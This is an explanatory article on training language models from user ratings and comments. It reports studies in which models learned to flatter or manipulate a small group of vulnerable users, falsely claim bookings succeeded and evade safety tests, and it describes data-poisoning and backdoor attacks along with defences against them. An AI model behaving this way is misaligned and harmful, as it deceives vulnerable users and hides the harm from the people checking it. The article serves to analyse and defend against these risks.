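|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would lower the ratings sharply, so training discourages it. Encouraging only the 2 per cent raises the overall average by 0.08, which an operator would probably overlook. But training acts on individual conversations, and in a conversation with one of those users, the harmful answer scores 4 points higher than the good one.

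In the main experiment, the model could recognise these users from a profile of each user, resembling ChatGPT's memory. The profiles of manipulable users mentioned traits such as trusting the chatbot too much, while the others described independent people. Williams and colleagues then replaced these traits with a favourite colour, red for the manipulable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles.

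The model could distinguish the two groups even without a profile. When both groups opened with identical messages and only their later replies showed which group they belonged to, 75 per cent of conversations with the targeted group became harmful, compared with 20 per cent of conversations with the other group. These follow-up tests used equal numbers of both groups, so they don't show that such subtle cues would be enough to find a group as small as 2 per cent of users.

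### Why safety tests and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with users who rewarded harm. When such users made up 2 per cent of the total, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. A general test rarely includes the user profile or the kind of request that triggers the learned behaviour. The company that trained the model can test it on conversations like those in training, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

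They also tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety datasets. This helped little in therapy conversations, even when the safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the training set. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer while still giving harmful advice.

A second approach used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned rejected answers into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge removed the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had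 succeeded, but it learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Users would eventually have discovered a false booking, but they might never have realised that the assistant had discouraged a trip to avoid a bad rating.

### How much simulated users can prove

All of these users were language models, instructed by Williams and colleagues to behave in a certain way. The researchers accept that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that reliably lead to good experiences, but say the experiments were meant to show that manipulation can emerge, not how common it would be. The result doesn't require most people to reward harmful answers, since 2 per cent of users was enough. An experiment with real users would have been expensive, and in some of these settings unethical.

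This reply is convincing about whether such users exist, but less convincing about how easily a model would find them, because the simulated users gave consistent ratings and, in the main experiment, came with informative profiles. Real ratings are rarer and noisier. Commercial developers also combine ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta did. The simulation's safety data was only a rough substitute for a reward that penalises false or harmful answers.

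*PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic than the people they talked with, but less sycophantic than simulated users. Simulated users may therefore approve too readily, although this doesn't show whether they reward manipulation more than people would.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with real users. The GPT-4o update and Meta's heart experiment support part of its result, since training on user approval changed the behaviour of deployed models in unwanted ways. Neither tested whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

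### Would written feedback be safer?

Both cases used ratings, but two of the causes would remain if users wrote comments instead. Approval would still differ from correctness, as in the earlier example of the misinformed user. Users would also still be unable to see everything the model does, so someone who received a false booking confirmation would write "Great, thank you!" as readily as they would click a thumbs-up.

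A written complaint, unlike a thumbs-down, gives a reason that someone can check. If a user writes "You booked the 5th, I asked for the 15th", a judge with access to the conversation and the booking record can verify both dates. But the developer has to build that check, and most of the methods in this article only test whether a new answer follows the comment. Praise, which causes much of the harm in these cases, often comes without a reason to check.

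Written feedback can also limit an update to the part of the answer that the user disliked, as in the water example. If a user responds to a warning about gambling with "Stop lecturing me", a hindsight policy might keep the warning and change only the tone. This works only if the model does not give in to pressure. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot with different personas when users pressed them to change their answers. The objective persona ended with 81.9 per cent accuracy, the baseline with 59.6 and a strongly sycophantic one with 8.7. If the hindsight policy abandons a correct answer because a user objects, self-distillation will train the model to give the wrong answer even when nobody has objected. Instructing the hindsight policy to stay objective might help, but the experiment did not include training on the objections.

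Written messages may make targeting easier, because they reveal more about a person than a click does. A model that learns to predict replies has to learn what pleases different kinds of users. The reward determines whether the model uses this knowledge to help users or to flatter them.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the closest direct comparison of the two signals. El and Zou trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. Each simulated person read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. One training method imitated the message that most of the audience chose. The other also trained the models to predict the audience's written thoughts.

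The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o detected each kind of harmful content. Each cell lists this percentage before training, after training on choices alone, and after training on choices and thoughts.

| Content | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 / 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 / 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 / 24.5 / 25.0 |
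| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 / 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 / 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6 / 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 / 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 / 6.6 / 5.5 |

Adding the written thoughts made the messages slightly more persuasive on average, but not more honest. Compared with training on choices alone, it increased harmful content in six of the ten cases, reduced it in three and made no difference in one. The audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or news articles behind them. In one sales pitch, the model trained on thoughts invented a silicone case for a watch, which readers couldn't have detected from the pitch. Because the audience couldn't check the facts, the experiment doesn't show what happens when people who can check them write corrections. It also didn't test methods such as rewriting and self-distillation.

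No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one copy of a model on real users' ratings and another on the same users' written corrections, then compared how sycophantic the two became.

Written feedback can also cause harm when users praise safe answers. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave 20 harmful requests to Qwen3-14B, which initially refused them or answered safely. A simulated user accepted and praised the refusals, for example by thanking the model for its clear and firm response. The model then learned from these comments by self-distillation, and each updated version became the teacher for the next round. On a separate test of harmful requests, its compliance rate rose from 31 per cent to 55 per cent when it trained on its ordinary answers, and to 64 per cent when it trained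 on answers written with the comment in view.

These results come from the most harmful stage of training, and the training requests were all harmful, unlike ordinary traffic. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but mixing them with harmful ones did not prevent it. The fixed comment "I like Owls" also made the model comply more often, while "Do not help with my request" did not. Checking whether users' comments are true would not have stopped this, because praise for a refusal contains nothing false.

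## Users who give false or hostile feedback

When everyone shares one set of weights, one person's feedback can change the answers other users get. A good correction can therefore help everybody, but people who want to make the model worse can also influence it. The manipulation in the previous section arose without any attacker, whereas here the feedback itself is bad. Some users sabotage the model. Others want answers that break its rules and, as Liu and colleagues found, praise the model when it complies. Still others give wrong feedback that they sincerely believe is correct.

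### Telling helpers from trolls

People have tried to teach public chatbots bad behaviour for years, most famously Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways for chatbots to learn from the public anyway. In a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, workers judged 31 per cent of visitors' messages to be poor, and 42 per cent of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate.

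To measure the damage trolls do, Ju and colleagues trained a small classifier on 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages. Simulated users labelled about ten messages each. When all the users were honest, the classifier's error rate was 4 per cent. It rose to 31 per cent when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time.

They then split the messages into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. A single disagreement may be an honest mistake, but a user who disagrees repeatedly is probably a troll. The table shows the classifier's percentage error rate.

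| Labels used for training | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who call subtle abuse safe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 21 |
| Without suspicious labels | 19 | 31 |
| Without suspicious users, then without suspicious labels | 12 | 28 |
| Without any trolls' data (possible only in a simulation) | 8 | 5 |

Judging users as well as labels removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, but it backfired against trolls who sent only subtle abuse and always labelled it safe. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because nobody in the data had labelled such messages correctly.

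In a check of 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, taking a user's other messages into account identified hostile messages better than judging each one alone. But those users had given no labels, so the check did not cover false feedback.

Discarding all feedback from hostile users would also waste some information. In the larger study of BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues classified about a quarter of the conversations as hostile. In those conversations, paid workers approved of 80.9 per cent of the chatbot messages that users liked and 76.6 per cent of the messages that users left unrated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7 and 84.8 per cent.

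### Planting false claims with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user's ratings could teach a model false facts and make it more likely to write insecure code. They simulated an attacker's ratings, mixed them with ordinary preference data, and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

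The first experiment used an attacker who could write directly into the training data. The trained model chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Training on ratings can therefore change what a model presents as fact, as well as its style, but an ordinary user cannot write directly into the training data.

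In the remaining experiments, the attacker could choose only the prompts and ratings, and the model wrote every answer. The table gives the percentage of answers with the planted content.

| Planted content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal exists | 5 | 51 to 65 | Model kept its old answers |
| False financial news | 34 | 80.7 | Model kept its old answers |
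| Insecure code | not given | 53 | 60 |

General test scores again stayed about the same. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so random guessing gives a score of about 50 per cent. A result of 51 per cent means the attack made the model unsure whether the animal exists, rather than convinced that it does.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write about the false facts in its own words. On this task it had no effect with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when the attacker supplied 40 per cent of them. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, the planted claim appeared in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model more readily adopts a pattern it has already learned than a claim that contradicts what it has learned. The coding result is the most worrying, because programmers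 ask open-ended questions and may not notice a missing security check.

Hillel and colleagues write that the attack also works with DPO, but they report figures of only 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for open questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that after DPO training with 10 per cent poisoned pairs, two models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but that this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

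An attacker who supplies a tenth of the training data has far more influence than one user of a popular product normally has. Commercial developers may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

### Why honest users may not outvote an attacker

Even a small share of false examples can have a large effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 false examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time.

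The likely reason is that most honest feedback concerns other subjects. Suppose a model trains on a million ratings, including 200 from an attacker that promote a false claim about an obscure medicine. If honest users have rated only five answers about that medicine, the attacker has supplied 98 per cent of the relevant feedback. The other ratings, on subjects such as recipes and emails, don't contradict the claim.

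Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested on a much larger scale whether an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents. They planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

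When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack's success.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, with no German in them. A second copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

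They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so training could link the German to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the effect stays hidden because ordinary chats contain no number lists. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. The strength of the backdoor is

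L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂) ]

Here n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 per cent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3 per cent.

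The experiments broadly support this. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, and Qwen3-8B needed at least about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. However, both Souly's and Clarke's teams trained language models to imitate poisoned text and did not use ratings or comments. For ratings, the evidence that dilution offers little protection comes from much smaller experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

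### Limits per user and agreement between users

An operator can cap how many of each user's ratings count. With a cap of five, an attacker who needs 200 ratings needs 40 accounts. The cap's effectiveness depends on how well the operator can tell accounts apart. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a related defence for an agent's stored notes and found that a quota per source worked only when combined with a reliable record of where each note came from. None of the studies in this section tested a cap when training a model's weights.

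Another option is to limit the influence of extreme feedback. Suppose five users' ratings imply that they value some feature of an answer at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100, and the last user is exaggerating. The average is 22.4, but the median is 3. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. A method based on the median limits the damage, under assumptions about the data and the available policies.

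If a training method ensures that none of its k raters can ever benefit from lying, the resulting policy can be k times worse for the group than the best one. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. The results are theoretical and assume that raters lie to get a policy they like better, which may not be true of vandals.

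Relying on agreement between users also fails when most of them are wrong. If eight of ten users reject a correct answer about a common misconception, a system that has only their feedback can't tell this apart from a case where the eight are right. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) simulated ten raters, of whom two were honest, three lied on some topics, and five approved of everything. Taking the median of the ratings did worse than ordinary learning. Checking about one interaction in 20 against the truth was enough for their method to learn whom to trust on which topic.

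Learning which users to trust can harm people with unusual but legitimate tastes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that can reverse the ratings of people who persistently disagree with the rest. This helps against saboteurs, but it would also reverse the preferences of a sincere minority.

### Checking feedback before training

Automatic filters have performed badly against poison that looks like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. The filters were three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions of these filters found none of the poison. The best one missed more than half and scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

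Those filters looked for odd or poor text, so they can miss a false claim that is well written. A developer could instead check the claim against reliable sources. Language models can do some of this work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that their judge preferred good answers to versions with a small planted error. But as noted earlier, judges also miss genuine improvements from users, so a strict check would reject some true corrections, especially those about recent facts that are in neither the judge nor its sources.

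### Separate weights, tests and rollback

Training a separate adapter for each user confines the damage from false or hostile feedback to the user who gave it. This protects other users from sincere mistakes as well as sabotage, without anyone having to decide who is right. But an accurate factual correction also helps only the user who made it. Learning can also be slower, as it was in OpenClaw-RL, although that experiment had no hostile users and did not test separation as a defence. A user could still train their own version of the model to give dangerous help, so the operator would need safety limits that personal training can't remove.

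An operator could keep each correction in the user's own adapter first, and add it to the shared weights only after checking it. This would combine some of the benefits of separate and shared updates, but it has not been tested against attackers.

Regression tests, which compare a new version of the model with the old one, catch general damage but can easily miss a planted claim. Standard test scores barely changed in the attacks by Hillel and colleagues or in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. A better test would include questions about the subjects in the latest feedback, particularly those with a sudden rise in ratings, but it would still miss a backdoor unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

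Rollback works only after somebody notices the problem. If the operator restores the old weights but leaves the false feedback in the training data, the next update can bring the problem back. Recording which feedback went into each version would let the operator remove the attacker's feedback. Continuing to train on clean data is less reliable. When Souly and colleagues tried it, one of their backdoors faded only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

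### Does written feedback give an attacker more control?

In principle, a written comment gives an attacker more control than a rating, which can only strengthen or weaken an answer that the model has already written. A comment can introduce a new claim and specify what should replace the old answer. The rewriting methods described earlier could put a false claim straight into the new training example.

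Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that hindsight self-distillation cannot by itself distinguish hostile feedback from honest feedback. An attacker's control therefore depends on how much the comment changes the model's probabilities. Suppose the model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital with probability 0.95, and a user insists the capital is Sydney. If the probability of Canberra falls only to 0.90 after the comment, Canberra's score is log(0.90 / 0.95), or about −0.05, and training changes little. If the probability falls to 0.20, the score is about −1.6.

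However, a developer can check a comment more easily than a rating. It is unknown which effect matters more. Hillel and colleagues used only ratings, and Ju and colleagues left attacks through written comments to later research. There seems to be no published experiment in which hostile users' comments, mixed with honest ones, changed the weights of a shared model.

The nearest evidence is in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studies a system that improves a file of written instructions, not the model's weights. The system compares the model's answers with reference answers and uses a language model to turn the failures into new rules. The attacker supplied some of the reference answers, but no comments.

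On short factual questions, with 30 per cent of the training references poisoned, all three runs ended with a lasting harmful rule. The model then gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions that contained the trigger and to none of the 200 that didn't. In the one run with a matched comparison, it answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 171 without the attack.

The same kind of attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where no run kept an exact version of the harmful rule. The model that wrote the rules tended to generalise and left out the specific details that the attack needed. When Koh and colleagues told it to preserve such details, a limit on the number of edits still removed the rule in two of three runs. Condensing users' comments into general advice before training might block some attacks in a similar way, but a short false claim could easily remain in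 the summary.
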